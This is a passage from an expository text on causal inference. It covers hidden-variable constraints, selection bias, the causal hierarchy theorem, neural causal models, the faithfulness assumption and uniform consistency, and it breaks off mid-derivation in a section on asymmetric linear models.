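Hidden-variable models can also restrict the data in ways that independence tests can't detect. *On the Testable Implications of Causal Models with Hidden Variables* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) compares two graphs that both contain the chain A → M → C → D and a hidden variable U that influences M and D. The second graph also has an arrow A → D. The only independence either graph implies among the observed variables is between A and C given M, so FCI returns the same PAG for both.

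In the first graph, the distribution of the measured variables is

P(a, m, c, d) = P(a) P(c | m) Σᵤ P(u) P(m | a, u) P(d | c, u)

Dividing both sides by P(a) P(c | m) and summing over m gives

Σₘ P(m | a) P(d | a, m, c) = Σᵤ P(u) P(d | c, u)

The right side does not contain a, so the left side must be the same for every value of A. This requirement is called a *Verma constraint*, and an analyst can check it because the left side uses only measured variables. In the second graph, the last factor becomes P(d | a, c, u), so the constraint no longer applies.

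For example, let A and U be fair coins. M is 1 only if both are 1, C copies M with probability 0.9, and D is 1 only if C and U are both 1. Among cases with C = 1, D is 1 with probability 0.5 if A = 0 and 0.9 if A = 1, so A appears to influence D directly. But the sum on the left equals 0.5 for both values of A, as it should if there is no direct arrow from A to D.

Richardson and colleagues explain that a Verma constraint is an independence in a modified distribution. Dividing by the factor for C is the same as intervening on C, so the constraint means that A and D would be independent if someone set C from outside. Passive data can reveal this without the experiment. They also give a graph that implies a Verma constraint but no independences. For that graph, FCI would return an edge between every pair of variables, with circles at both ends of each edge.

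Independence tests miss most of the distinctions that data could support, at least in small systems. Ansanelli, Wolfe and Spekkens (2025), in *The Observational Partial Order of Causal Structures with Latent Variables*, fixed the order of the measured variables and grouped graphs by the distributions they can produce. Independences alone single out 10 of the 15 groups with three variables, but fewer than 10% of the groups with four. Verma constraints distinguish some of the remaining groups, but not all. *Deriving Complete Constraints in Hidden Variable Models* (2026) notes that for discrete variables, generalised independences of this kind are the only equations the models imply. Hidden variables also imply inequalities, which Ansanelli and colleagues found in at least 85% of the four-variable groups.

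Assumptions about the form of a model's equations can allow further tests. If one hidden ability influences four test scores linearly, no two scores are independent, even given the others. But the covariances satisfy constraints such as cov(1,3) × cov(2,4) = cov(1,4) × cov(2,3). Dai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Latent Variable Causal Discovery under Selection Bias* that these constraints can be used to rule out a model in which the scores all influence one another directly, which FCI cannot do.

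### Selection bias

Two variables can also be dependent because of how cases enter the data. *Selection bias* arises when the variables under study, or their causes, influence which cases the sample includes. Every recorded case has the same value of the variable "included", so the analyst has conditioned on it without choosing to. If two variables both influence inclusion, then inclusion is a collider, and the two variables can become dependent in the sample.

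Zhang describes a randomised trial of a drug that does nothing except cause side effects. The side effects are worse for sicker patients, who are more likely to drop out. The treated patients who remain are therefore healthier than the control group and recover faster, so the drug appears to work. Recruiting more patients would not remove the bias.

Selection also gives a fourth model of the exercise table. Suppose X and Y are independent coin flips, but people whose values match are four times as likely to answer the survey. The four combinations are equally common in the population, but among respondents they have probabilities 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, as in the table. If an intervention made everyone exercise, half of the population would still sleep well, because exercise doesn't affect sleep in this model. But good sleepers would outnumber bad sleepers four to one among respondents, so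 P(Y=1) would be 0.8 in the survey. A researcher who used the same survey to measure the results of an experiment would therefore find what the forward model predicts.

*Distinguishability of causal structures under latent confounding and selection* (Carey, Ansanelli and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar example to show how selection differs from a hidden common cause. Under selection, intervening on one variable can change who is included in the sample, and therefore the distribution of the other variable within it.

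The marks in a PAG have weaker meanings when selection is possible. On an edge between A and B, a tail at A means that A influences either B or inclusion in the sample, while an arrowhead at A rules out both. A plain line A — B means that A and B both influence inclusion. In the Y structure, the arrowheads at sleep rule out an influence on inclusion, so the tail at sleep still means that sleep influences concentration. *Local Constraint-Based Causal Discovery under Selection Bias* (2022) proves that this effect remains unconfounded even if the system contains causal loops.

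### Adjusting for everything

Researchers often adjust for every variable measured before treatment, hoping to remove as much confounding as possible. *To Adjust or Not to Adjust* (2014) contrasts the advice of the statisticians Rubin and Rosenbaum with Pearl's warning that adjusting for such a variable can create bias. Pearl's warning concerns the *M-shaped graph*, as in this example:

exercise ← health anxiety → doctor's visit ← chronic pain → poor sleep

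The survey measures exercise, poor sleep and whether the person saw a doctor beforehand. Exercise has no effect on sleep. A plain comparison correctly finds no effect, because the doctor's visit is a collider that blocks the path between them. Adjusting for the visit opens the path and makes exercise and poor sleep dependent, just as the witness's report of a tail made two independent coins dependent.

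Suppose anxiety and pain are independent and each affects half of the people. Everyone with either condition sees a doctor, and nobody else does. Exercise matches anxiety with probability 0.9, and poor sleep matches pain with probability 0.9. If we adjust for doctor visits, the adjustment formula falsely shows exercise reducing poor sleep by 23 percentage points. If both probabilities are 0.7, the false effect is only about 5 points.

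*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) shows that in a linear model the bias is proportional to the product of the strengths of all four arrows, so one weak arrow makes it small. *To Adjust or Not to Adjust* also cites simulations in which the bias was small in many realistic settings. In a linear model, the bias from omitting a real common cause depends on the product of only two strengths, so leaving out a doubtful variable can be the worse mistake. Restricting who is included in a study can have the same effect as adjusting. *Complementary strengths of the Neyman-Rubin and graphical causal frameworks* (2025) gives the example of a study of preterm delivery that includes only mothers without diabetes.

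*Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) recommends adjusting only for earlier variables that influence the treatment, the outcome or both, if adjustment can work at all. This rule would exclude the doctor's visit. But if the visit also influenced both exercise and sleep, the answer would be wrong whether or not we adjusted for it.

The analyst can tell from the data that the visit is a collider if exercise has no effect on sleep, because exercise and sleep are then independent until the analyst conditions on the visit. If exercise does affect sleep, all three variables are dependent whatever the analyst conditions on, and FCI marks both ends of every edge with a circle. A graph in which the visit is a common cause of exercise and sleep then fits the same data exactly, and adjusting for the visit is correct in that graph.

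## The theorem that observations almost never determine interventions

Two causal graphs can fit a survey of exercise, sleep and doctor's visits exactly, even though adjusting for the visits is correct in only one of them. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved that for every causal model of two or more measured variables, there is another that matches it on all observations but gives a different result for at least one intervention. They proved a similar but slightly weaker result for the step from experiments to counterfactuals.

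### Seeing, doing and imagining

In *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy*, Shpitser and Pearl (2008) describe a three-level hierarchy of causal questions, in which each level requires more detailed information than the one below.

- The *observational* level contains only the observational distribution.
- The *interventional* level contains one distribution for every possible intervention, including doing nothing.
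- The *counterfactual* level contains the joint probabilities of what would happen to the same case under different interventions.

We can answer all three kinds of question with a fully specified model. Each setting of the noise terms represents one individual case, and solving the equations with that setting gives the values of the variables in that case. The probability of a result is the sum of the probabilities of all the settings that lead to it. For an intervention, we replace an equation before solving. For a counterfactual, we solve both the original and the altered equations with the same noise.

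In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, a quarter of patients are naturally resistant to a disease. A drug helps these patients and harms the rest. Most resistant patients have a symptom that leads doctors to prescribe the drug.

| Level | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Observational | How many patients who took the drug survived? | 74%, against 32% of those who did not take it |
| Interventional | How many would survive if everyone took it? | 25%, against 40% if nobody did |
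| Counterfactual | Of the untreated patients who died, how many would have survived with the drug? | About 2% |

A randomised trial could measure the interventional figures, but nobody can go back and treat the patients who died. According to *3 layer causal hierarchy*, computing the probability that they would have survived with treatment requires the model's equations, or at least some of their properties.

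### What the theorem covers

The causal hierarchy theorem covers models with no causal loops and finitely many measured variables, each with finitely many values. The equations can take any form. The noise terms may depend on one another, so the models can include hidden common causes.

The theorem concerns *collapse* between levels. The interventional level collapses to the observational level for a true model M if every model of the same variables that matches M's observational distribution also matches M on every intervention. A researcher with unlimited observations could then use any model that fits them to correctly predict the effects of interventions. Similarly, the counterfactual level collapses to the interventional level if every model that matches M on all interventions also matches it on all counterfactuals.

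Bareinboim and colleagues proved that the models for which any collapse occurs have measure zero. They count models that agree at all three levels as one, and represent each by a finite list of probabilities, or a point in a finite-dimensional space. A set of measure zero has no volume in that space, just as a line has no volume in a cube. A model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over the space therefore has zero probability of collapse.

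In exceptional cases, experiments do determine counterfactuals. Suppose X is a fair coin and Y := X. Any model that matches the experiments must give Y the same value as X in every case, which determines all the counterfactuals.

Models that have measure zero are not necessarily rare in practice. Models in which two measured variables are independent have measure zero, because independence requires an exact equality between probabilities, but they include many sparse systems of a kind that may be common in the real world. This limitation does not affect the result about interventions, because the proof shows that the interventional level never collapses to the observational one. The theorem thus gives mathematical support to the philosophical slogan "no causes in, no causes out".

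### Building the rival models

To prove that observations never determine all interventions, Bareinboim and colleagues construct a rival for any given model M. Suppose first that some intervention in M changes the probabilities of other variables. The rival has a single hidden variable H, with one value for each possible row of the data table. H takes each value with the probability that M gives that row, and every measured variable copies its entry from the row. The rival therefore has the same observational distribution as M, but none of its measured variables influences any other. For the forward model of exercise and sleep, H has four values with probabilities 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, and the rival makes the same predictions about interventions as the common-cause model.

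If no intervention in M has any effect, the rival must include an effect that observations do not reveal. Suppose that in M treatment X and recovery Y are independent and each has probability 1/2, so a quarter of patients go untreated and do not recover. In the rival, treatment would have cured exactly these patients. None of them is treated, so the data are the same, but P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) is 3/4 in the rival and 1/2 in M. Knowing that treatment comes before recovery would not rule out either model.

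A rival that matches M on every experiment requires a subtler change. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) starts from a model in which half of the patients recover with or without treatment, and the other half do not recover either way. Nobody takes the treatment unless an experimenter assigns it. Ibeling and Icard construct the rival by moving a small share ε of all patients out of each half. One share now recovers only if treated, and the other only if untreated. The recovery rate with treatment is still (1/2 − ε) + ε = 1/2, and so is the rate without it. But treatment now helps some patients and harms equally many, whereas in the original model it affects nobody.

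The same kind of shift is possible in most models. It requires that, among the people who would go untreated if left alone, the proportion who would recover without treatment and the proportion who would recover with it both lie strictly between 0 and 1. Collapse can therefore occur only in models where one of these proportions is exactly 0 or 1, so the set of models where it occurs has measure zero.

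### Two coins

Increasing ε to 1/2 gives a model in which treatment makes a difference to everyone. Ibeling and Icard describe a version of it with two fair coins, U₁ and U₂, each 0 or 1. The equations are X := U₁ and Y := XU₂ + (1 − X)(1 − U₂), so Y is 1 exactly when X equals U₂. (This is the earlier model Y := X × N₂ with the values renamed.)

Setting X to 1 makes Y equal U₂, and setting X to 0 makes Y equal 1 − U₂. Half of the patients recover either way, so a trial of any size would find no effect on the recovery rate.

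The *probability of necessity and sufficiency* is the probability that a person would recover with treatment and would not recover without it. In the two-coin model, this is true of everyone with U₂ = 1, so the probability is 1/2. If the two outcomes were independent, it would be 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. In the model Y := U₂, where treatment affects nobody, it is 0. All three models give the same results in every experiment on X and Y. The difference could still matter, because a doctor who could measure U₂ could cure everyone in the two-coin model.

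### Why no test can verify collapse

Some critics object that "measure zero" depends on the choice of measure. Ibeling and Icard therefore prove a version of the theorem that uses closeness between distributions instead. Their main theorem concerns the interventional and counterfactual levels, and they prove separately that the interventional level never collapses to the observational level. Their results also extend to systems with infinitely many variables, provided no single outcome of the whole system has positive probability.

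Each point in their space is a complete set of experimental results, with one distribution for every intervention. Points are close if they give similar probabilities. A set is *open* if every point in it is surrounded by a region inside the set. A set is *nowhere dense* if every open region contains a smaller open region with no points from the set. A line in a plane is an example. A *meager* set is a union of countably many nowhere dense sets. Ibeling and Icard proved that the experimental results that determine all counterfactuals form a meager set. As in the measure-zero argument, collapse requires an exact equality, and an arbitrarily small change in the probabilities can break it.

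The theorem also limits what tests can establish. Ibeling and Icard call a hypothesis *verifiable* if there is a series of tests on growing samples whose chance of accepting the hypothesis stays below a fixed bound at every sample size when it is false, and approaches 1 when it is true. By a known result, the verifiable hypotheses are exactly the open sets. If a hypothesis is true of some distribution but false of others arbitrarily close to it, no finite sample can reliably distinguish those distributions.

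A meager set contains no open set except the empty one. So researchers cannot verify any assumption that would let them infer all counterfactuals from experimental results, even if they could run every possible experiment as often as they liked. In the example Y := X, they would need to establish recovery rates of exactly 100% with treatment and 0% without, but rates of 99.9% and 0.1% would produce nearly the same data.

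The practical loss can be small, however. With rates of 99.9% and 0.1%, treatment must make the difference for between 99.8% and 99.9% of people. The theorem shows only that some counterfactual remains undetermined, not how wide its range is.

Observations cannot verify some of the assumptions that justify conclusions about interventions. The forward and common-cause models, for example, produce the same table, so no test on observations can verify that exercise and sleep have no hidden common cause.

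### Neural networks that fit the data and get interventions wrong

A large enough neural network can approximate any function, but it may still not learn the true causal model, however many observations it is trained on. Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021) show why in *The Causal-Neural Connection*. In their *neural causal models*, a separate network computes each variable from its parents and from random numbers between 0 and 1. Two networks can share a random number, which then acts as a hidden common cause.

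Xia and colleagues proved that every structural causal model covered by the hierarchy theorem has a neural causal model that matches it at all three levels. But training on observations optimizes the match only at the observational level. The hierarchy theorem therefore still applies, and a neural model can fit the observations perfectly yet predict the effects of interventions incorrectly.

In one of their examples, a hidden variable influences both diet and blood pressure. High blood pressure affects 37.5% of people who eat many vegetables and about 70% of those who do not. The rate would be 46.9% if everyone ate many vegetables and 65.6% if nobody did. A neural model with an arrow from diet to blood pressure and no random number shared between them could fit the observations exactly, but it would predict that eating many vegetables lowers the rate by 32 percentage points, when the true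 reduction is 19.

Xia and colleagues solve this by building an assumed causal graph into the model. Each network's inputs include only its variable's parents in the graph, and two networks share random numbers only if a two-headed arrow connects their variables. To test whether the graph and the observations determine an effect, they train two copies of the model. Both copies must fit the data, but training pushes the estimated effect up in one and down in the other. With perfect training and unlimited data, the two estimates match if and only if the effect is identifiable, assuming every combination of values has positive probability. In the diet example they would differ, even with the correct graph.

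The researchers tested the method on eight small graphs, using 10,000 observations per trial. In the four graphs where the effect is identifiable, the gap between the copies gradually shrank towards zero. In the other four, the gap grew quickly and stayed large.

Xia and colleagues also compared the constrained model with an ordinary generative network, using between 1,000 and a million observations. The ordinary network cannot represent interventions, so they used its estimate of P(y | x) as its estimate of the effect. It fitted the observations better as the sample grew, but its estimate of the effect stayed wrong in three of the four graphs. It was right in the M-shaped graph, where the association equals the effect. For the other three, they had chosen true models in which the association differed from the effect by at least 5 percentage points. The experiment therefore shows that more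 data does not correct the error, but not how often such errors occur in practice.

### What an assumed graph adds

Bareinboim and colleagues stress that causal inference remains possible despite the theorem. The theorem rules out determining the effects of *every* intervention from observations alone, but a researcher who assumes a causal graph may be able to identify particular effects. If the graph has no hidden common causes, all effects are identifiable.

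With hidden common causes, the answer depends on the graph. Suppose X influences Y and the two also share a hidden cause. Bareinboim and colleagues give two models with this graph and the same observations, in which P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) is 5/8 and 1/4. Measuring one more variable can remove the ambiguity. Suppose exercise X affects sleep Y only by making people tired in the evening, Z, and the hidden cause of exercise and sleep does not affect tiredness:

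X → Z → Y, with X ↔ Y

The effect of exercise on tiredness is then simply P(z | x). The effect of tiredness on sleep follows from adjusting for exercise, which blocks the path through the hidden cause. Combining the two gives the *front-door formula*:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(z | x) Σ_x′ P(y | z, x′) P(x′)

For example, suppose half of people exercise, and 80% of them are tired in the evening, compared with 20% of those who don't exercise. Among people who exercise, 80% of those who are tired and 40% of the rest sleep well. Among people who don't, 60% of those who are tired and 20% of the rest sleep well. Overall, 72% of people who exercise sleep well, compared with 28% of those who don't. Averaged over the two exercise groups, tired people would sleep well 70% of the time and others 30%, so the formula gives 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% good sleepers if everyone exercised and 38% if nobody did.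 Every model with this graph and these observations gives the same two figures.

Some effects are identifiable even when the researcher does not know the graph, such as the effect of sleep on concentration in the Y structure. The rival model, in which one hidden variable sets the value of every observed variable, also fits those data. But in that model exercise and quiet are exactly independent even though they share a cause, a coincidence that faithfulness excludes.

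## Faithfulness and effects that nearly cancel

Most methods for learning a causal graph from observations delete the arrow between two variables when conditioning on some set of other variables makes the two independent. This step relies on *faithfulness*, the assumption that the data contain no conditional independences beyond those the true graph implies. The causal Markov condition alone does not justify the step, because it implies that a missing arrow produces an independence but also allows independences between variables joined by an arrow.

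Spirtes and Zhang (2014), in *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption*, distinguish what the Markov and faithfulness assumptions contribute. If conditioning on any set of other variables leaves A and B dependent, the Markov condition alone guarantees an arrow between them. If conditioning on some set makes them independent, only faithfulness justifies leaving the arrow out. A learner that didn't assume faithfulness could never rule out the complete graphs, because they fit any distribution. Under both assumptions, the exact distribution is enough to recover the whole equivalence class.

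### A direct effect that cancels an indirect one

Suppose exercise (X₁) makes people tired in the evening (X₂), and tiredness improves their sleep (X₃), but exercise also disturbs sleep directly. The equations are linear, and the noise terms are independent and Gaussian with variance 1:

X₁ := N₁

X₂ := 0.5X₁ + N₂

X₃ := −0.3X₁ + 0.6X₂ + N₃

Each extra unit of exercise improves sleep by 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 through tiredness and worsens it by 0.3 directly. The two effects cancel, so exercise and sleep are independent. They become dependent given tiredness, and the other two pairs are dependent whether or not we condition on the third variable. The collider exercise → tiredness ← sleep implies the same dependences and independences, so a learner that assumes faithfulness will return the collider.

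The collider also fits the numbers. If X₃ has variance 1.36 and X₂ := 0.5X₁ + 0.44X₃ + noise, with suitable noise, the observational distribution is the same. But this model predicts that making people more tired would leave their sleep unchanged, when in fact each unit of tiredness improves sleep by 0.6. More data cannot reveal the error, because the distribution is faithful to the wrong graph. (If the noise were not Gaussian, the shape of the distribution could still reveal it.)

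An analyst who knew the order of the variables, and that they had no hidden common causes, would not make this mistake. Regressing X₃ on X₁ and X₂ recovers the coefficients −0.3 and 0.6. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013) point out in *Geometry of the Faithfulness Assumption in Causal Inference* that a known order reduces the problem to testing whether each coefficient is zero.

If the direct effect is −0.28 instead of −0.3, the total effect of exercise on sleep is 0.02, and their correlation is about 0.017. With 1,000 observations, a standard test at the 5% level has only about an 8% chance of detecting that correlation. An 80% chance requires about 27,000 observations, compared with 37 for the correlation between exercise and tiredness. If the direct effect were −0.298, an 80% chance of detecting the correlation between exercise and sleep would require 2.7 million.

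Until there is enough data for the test to detect the correlation, the learner keeps returning the wrong collider. With more data, it finds no independences and returns three undirected edges, which represent all six complete graphs and so leave every direction undetermined.

### Exact cancellations have measure zero

X₁ and X₃ are uncorrelated when a₁₃ = −a₁₂a₂₃, where aᵢⱼ is the coefficient on the arrow from Xᵢ to Xⱼ. The combinations of coefficients that satisfy this equation form a surface in three-dimensional space, so exact cancellations have measure zero.

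In *Uniform consistency in causal inference*, Robins, Scheines and colleagues (2003) give this as one reason to take faithfulness seriously. They add that researchers often rely on faithfulness implicitly. For example, someone who drops a variable from a study because its regression coefficient is small is treating independence as evidence of no effect.

However, systems with a missing arrow also have measure zero, because a missing arrow is a coefficient of exactly zero. Defenders of faithfulness therefore have to give missing arrows a positive probability and cancellations a probability of zero. They usually argue that a missing arrow has a simple explanation, that no mechanism connects the two variables, whereas a cancellation requires separate mechanisms to match by accident. The measure-zero argument doesn't establish this claim about how the system arose.

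Faithfulness also excludes most of the conditional independence patterns that probability theory allows. Robins and colleagues cite a count of 18,300 such patterns for distributions over four variables. DAGs on those variables can faithfully represent fewer than 1,000 of them.

Even if exact cancellations never occur, near-cancellations have positive volume, and in a finite sample they can look the same.

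### No guarantee at any sample size

A procedure that may answer "no conclusion" can still be reliable in two different senses. It is *pointwise consistent* if, for each possible system, the probability of a wrong answer approaches zero as the sample grows. It is *uniformly consistent* if the worst-case probability over all possible systems approaches zero:

sup over systems M of P_M(wrong answer after n observations) → 0

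When the procedure tests whether an effect has a certain value, missing a difference smaller than some fixed margin does not count as an error under this definition, and the margin can be as small as we like. Only uniform consistency lets a researcher choose in advance a sample size that limits the risk of error, because with pointwise consistency alone, the sample size needed depends on the unknown system. In the exercise example, any nonzero total effect can be detected with enough data, but at every sample size some effects are too small to detect.

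Robins and colleagues proved that, under the Markov and faithfulness assumptions, some causal questions have pointwise consistent tests but no uniformly consistent ones. (They exclude tests that never reach a conclusion.) Either hidden common causes or an unknown time order is enough to produce this result.

In their example of a hidden common cause, smoking has a standardised effect of 0.72 on disease. An unmeasured variable raises smoking by 0.9 and lowers disease by 0.8, which adds 0.9 × (−0.8) = −0.72 to the correlation between smoking and disease and makes it zero. Changing any of these numbers slightly makes the system faithful, but the correlation can still be as close to zero as we like. Knowing that smoking comes before disease does not help, because nobody can adjust for the unmeasured variable.

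When the time order is unknown, they use the Y structure, in which exercise and a quiet bedroom improve sleep, and sleep improves concentration. In a rival graph, concentration influences sleep, and exercise and quiet each influence both. The rival lacks only an arrow between exercise and quiet, so it can reproduce any distribution in which those two are independent, including the one from the Y structure. To match the Y structure's distribution exactly, effects in the rival must cancel, which faithfulness forbids. But a tiny change in the rival's coefficients removes the cancellation and barely alters the distribution. So for any sample size, some faithful rival in which sleep has no effect on concentration cannot be reliably distinguished from a Y structure in which the effect is large.

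So no confidence interval for such an effect can be both valid and certain to exclude false values as the sample grows. In linear Gaussian systems with possible hidden causes, measuring more variables doesn't remove the problem. A randomised experiment removes it, because randomisation makes the association equal to the effect.

A Bayesian analysis is less pessimistic because it averages over systems instead of considering only the worst case. With a fixed, smooth prior, the prior probability of systems that could still mislead the analyst shrinks as the sample grows. This argument also depends on how plausible hidden causes are. Robins and colleagues note that the posterior odds may not converge on either answer if the prior probability of no hidden common cause is very small relative to the sample size.

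### How much strong faithfulness excludes

One remedy is to assume that near-cancellations do not occur. Zhang and Spirtes (2003), in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference*, define a Gaussian distribution as *λ-strong-faithful* to a graph if every partial correlation that the graph doesn't force to be zero is larger than λ in absolute value. A partial correlation is the correlation that remains between two variables after conditioning on others. In the example with a direct effect of −0.28, the smallest relevant correlation is 0.017, so the assumption allows the example when λ = 0.01 but excludes it when λ = 0.02.

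Zhang and Spirtes proved that, for any fixed λ above zero, a learner can recover the equivalence class with uniform consistency if there are no hidden common causes. The usual algorithms achieve this without modification. But the excluded systems now have positive volume, and Uhler and colleagues asked how large that volume is.

In the complete graph on three variables, with every coefficient between −1 and 1, each system is a point in a cube. Each of the three pairs of variables has one correlation and one partial correlation, and setting any of these six quantities to zero gives a surface. Three of the surfaces are flat and correspond to a missing arrow, while the other three are curved and correspond to cancellations, such as a₁₃ = −a₁₂a₂₃. Strong faithfulness excludes a slab around each surface. For λ = 0.01, the six slabs fill about 6% of the cube.

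The number of surfaces grows quickly. A complete graph on ten variables has 45 pairs, and each pair has 256 possible conditioning sets, giving 11,520 surfaces. The equations also have higher degree in larger and denser graphs, so the surfaces can curve more and have more area.

In simulations, Uhler and colleagues generated 10,000 random graphs for each of several densities, with three, five or ten variables, and drew the coefficients uniformly between −1 and 1. The proportion that violated strong faithfulness rose with the number of variables, with density and with λ. They also proved lower bounds for particular types of graph. The formulas give the following values for ten variables:

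| Graph on ten variables | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, lower bound | 61% | 9% | 1% |
| Single ring of adjacencies, lower bound | 99% | 37% | 4% |
| Eight parallel paths from one cause to one outcome, lower bound | over 99% | over 99% | 64% |
| Random graph with two neighbours per variable on average, simulated | nearly 100% | about 90% | about 70% |

The sampling error in a correlation is roughly 1/√n, so the values of λ in the three columns match the sampling error at about 100, 10,000 and a million observations. Even with a million observations, about 70% of these sparse ten-variable systems contain a relevant correlation no larger than the sampling error.

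Some violations would not mislead a learner. For example, the two ends of a long chain are nearly uncorrelated, but no arrow joins them, so a learner has no arrow to miss. Uhler and colleagues therefore repeated the count using only pairs joined by an arrow and conditioning sets of limited size. The proportions fell only slightly. Some of the remaining violations involve arrows so weak that missing them would do little harm.

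To distinguish violations caused by weak arrows from those caused by cancellation, they also required every coefficient to be at least 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 in absolute value. This greatly reduced the violations in trees, where only one path joins any two variables, so no effects can cancel. It made hardly any difference in graphs with many parallel paths, where strong effects can still offset each other.

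The percentages depend on how the coefficients are drawn. More weight near zero would give more violations, and more weight near −1 and 1 would give fewer. Nobody knows which distribution describes real systems, so the figures do not estimate how often causal discovery fails in practice. They do show that a "measure zero" result gives little reassurance about finite samples.

### Weaker assumptions

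Learning algorithms can also assume less than faithfulness and give less complete answers. *Adjacency-faithfulness* requires only that two variables joined by an arrow are dependent given every set of other variables. Spirtes and Zhang explain that, under this assumption, a cautious algorithm can detect when the data give conflicting evidence about whether a variable C is a collider between A and B. It checks every set that separates A from B, rather than just one, and marks the triple A — C — B as ambiguous if C belongs to some of these sets but not others. If the test results are correct, all its other conclusions are too.

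*Triangle-faithfulness* is weaker still. It applies only to sets of three variables that are all adjacent to one another, and it rules out cancellations like the one in the exercise example. If it holds, along with the Markov condition, and the true graph has no superfluous arrows, any other violation of faithfulness can be detected as a contradiction in the data.

The following system, which has no triangles, shows how:

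X₁ → X₂ → X₃ → X₄, with X₁ → X₄

Let the coefficients along the chain be 0.2, 0.8 and 1, and let the direct effect of X₁ on X₄ be 0.5, with noise of variance 1 as before. X₁ and X₂ are then exactly independent given X₄, although an arrow joins them. A learner that deletes this arrow is left with X₁ → X₄ ← X₃ — X₂, where X₃ is not a collider. This graph implies that X₁ and X₂ are unconditionally independent, but their covariance is 0.2. Spirtes and Zhang describe a very conservative version of the algorithm that checks for such contradictions and would not confirm that the arrow is missing.

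To get guarantees that hold uniformly, they strengthen the assumption to *k-triangle-faithfulness*. For an arrow X → Z with coefficient e, in a triangle whose third variable Y is not a collider between X and Z, it requires

|partial correlation of X and Z given W| ≥ k × |e|

for every set W that excludes Y. If Y is a collider, the same must hold for every W that includes it. The variables are scaled to have variance 1. Unlike strong faithfulness, this allows arbitrarily weak arrows, and excludes only correlations that are too small relative to the arrow. In the exercise example with a direct effect of −0.28, the correlation is about 7% of the scaled coefficient, so k = 0.1 would exclude the system and k = 0.05 would not.

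Under this assumption, Spirtes and Zhang's procedure estimates some coefficients with uniform consistency and returns "Unknown" for the others. It may omit an arrow, but only if the arrow is so weak that the estimates are still nearly correct. The proof covers linear Gaussian systems with a fixed number of variables and no hidden common causes. The procedure also needs more tests than the usual algorithms, and its larger conditioning sets make each test less powerful.

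*Nonlinearity, Feedback and Uniform Consistency in Causal Structural Learning* (Wang, 2023) extended the uniform guarantee to nonlinear and non-Gaussian systems whose probabilities change smoothly. Without a smoothness condition of this kind, uniformly consistent tests of conditional independence may not exist. The number of tests can grow as n² × 2ⁿ⁻² for n variables, which is about 100 million when n is 20.

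Wang also simulated how strict an assumption k-triangle-faithfulness is in linear Gaussian systems. It holds trivially in graphs without triangles, so sparse graphs often satisfy it. To test dense graphs, Wang generated 10,000 graphs with ten variables and an average of between five and nine neighbours per variable, and looked for the largest k that every system satisfied. The average was 1.65 × 10⁻⁷. This figure reflects the worst systems, not typical ones. But a guarantee that covered the worst systems would be useless, because detecting a correlation that small takes hundreds of trillions of observations.

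Other methods look for the graph with the fewest arrows. Raskutti and Uhler's *sparsest permutation* method tries every ordering of the variables. For each ordering, it draws an arrow from an earlier variable to a later one if the two are dependent given all the other variables that precede the later one. It then keeps the ordering that produces the fewest arrows. If the test results are correct, the method finds the true graph's equivalence class when the true graph has fewer arrows than all the graphs that satisfy the Markov condition but are outside that class.

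This method succeeds in the four-variable system, where the true graph has four arrows and any graph without an arrow between X₁ and X₂ needs five. It fails in the original exercise example because the false collider has two arrows and the true graph has three. *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of non-Gaussian Causal Effects Under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption* (2021) lists as open questions whether uniform guarantees can extend to this kind of sparsity assumption and whether they can allow hidden common causes.

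### Thermostats and organisms

The measure-zero defence is most convincing when the coefficients come from unrelated mechanisms, which is not the case in a regulated system such as a house with a heating controller that reads the outdoor temperature. If the heating does not change, each degree the outdoor temperature falls lowers the indoor temperature by 0.5 degrees. Each extra kilowatt of heating raises it by 2 degrees. The installer programs the controller to add 0.25 kilowatts for each degree the outdoor temperature falls, which raises the indoor temperature by 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 degrees, so the indoor temperature no longer depends on the weather.

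Suppose the heating also varies a little for other reasons, such as fluctuations in the boiler. Outdoor and indoor temperatures are then independent, but both are correlated with heating. As in the exercise example, a learner that assumes faithfulness infers a collider:

outdoor temperature → heating ← indoor temperature

It would conclude that turning up the heating cannot warm the house.

If the heating followed the controller exactly, it too would be uncorrelated with the indoor temperature, so the two would appear unconnected. Even an analyst who knew the correct graph could not estimate the effect of heating, because days with the same weather would always have the same amount of heating.

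The installer deliberately makes the effects cancel, although a smooth distribution over all three coefficients gives cancellation probability zero. If the owner insulates the house so that a degree of cooling outdoors lowers the indoor temperature by only 0.3 degrees, the installer will reprogram the controller to add 0.15 kilowatts, and the effects will cancel again. An ordinary thermostat, which reads the indoor temperature, produces a similar pattern over time, although its graph needs separate variables for successive moments to avoid a loop.

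Organisms regulate themselves similarly. Sweating and shivering keep a person's core temperature nearly constant in hot and cold weather, so the correlation between core temperature and the weather understates how strongly the weather would affect core temperature without these responses. Natural selection can favour such responses, so the same near-cancellation may occur in every member of a species.

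Regulation is rarely perfect, so exact faithfulness may still hold. But a regulator that removes 93% of a disturbance leaves about as much as the direct effect of −0.28 left in the exercise example, where a learner needed about 27,000 observations to detect the remainder. Data from outside the regulator's range can be more informative. On days so cold that the heating is at full power, the indoor temperature falls with the outdoor temperature, and the effect of the weather becomes visible.

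## Assumptions about mechanisms and the shortest description

Even when the data are faithful and there are no hidden common causes, independences do not determine the direction of either arrow in the chain of exercise, sleep and concentration. A researcher can also make assumptions about the equations, such as the shape of the noise or how it combines with the causes. Each assumption excludes some rival models that would otherwise fit the data exactly.

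### A straight line that fits in only one direction

Suppose X measures how much people exercise and Y how well they sleep, both relative to the average. The true model is linear:

X := N₁

Y := X + N₂

The noise terms are independent, and each is uniform between −1 and 1. If we regress sleep on exercise, the residual is N₂, which has the same distribution at every level of exercise.

Now regress exercise on sleep. The best line predicts X as Y/2, so the residual is

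R = X − Y/2 = (X − N₂)/2

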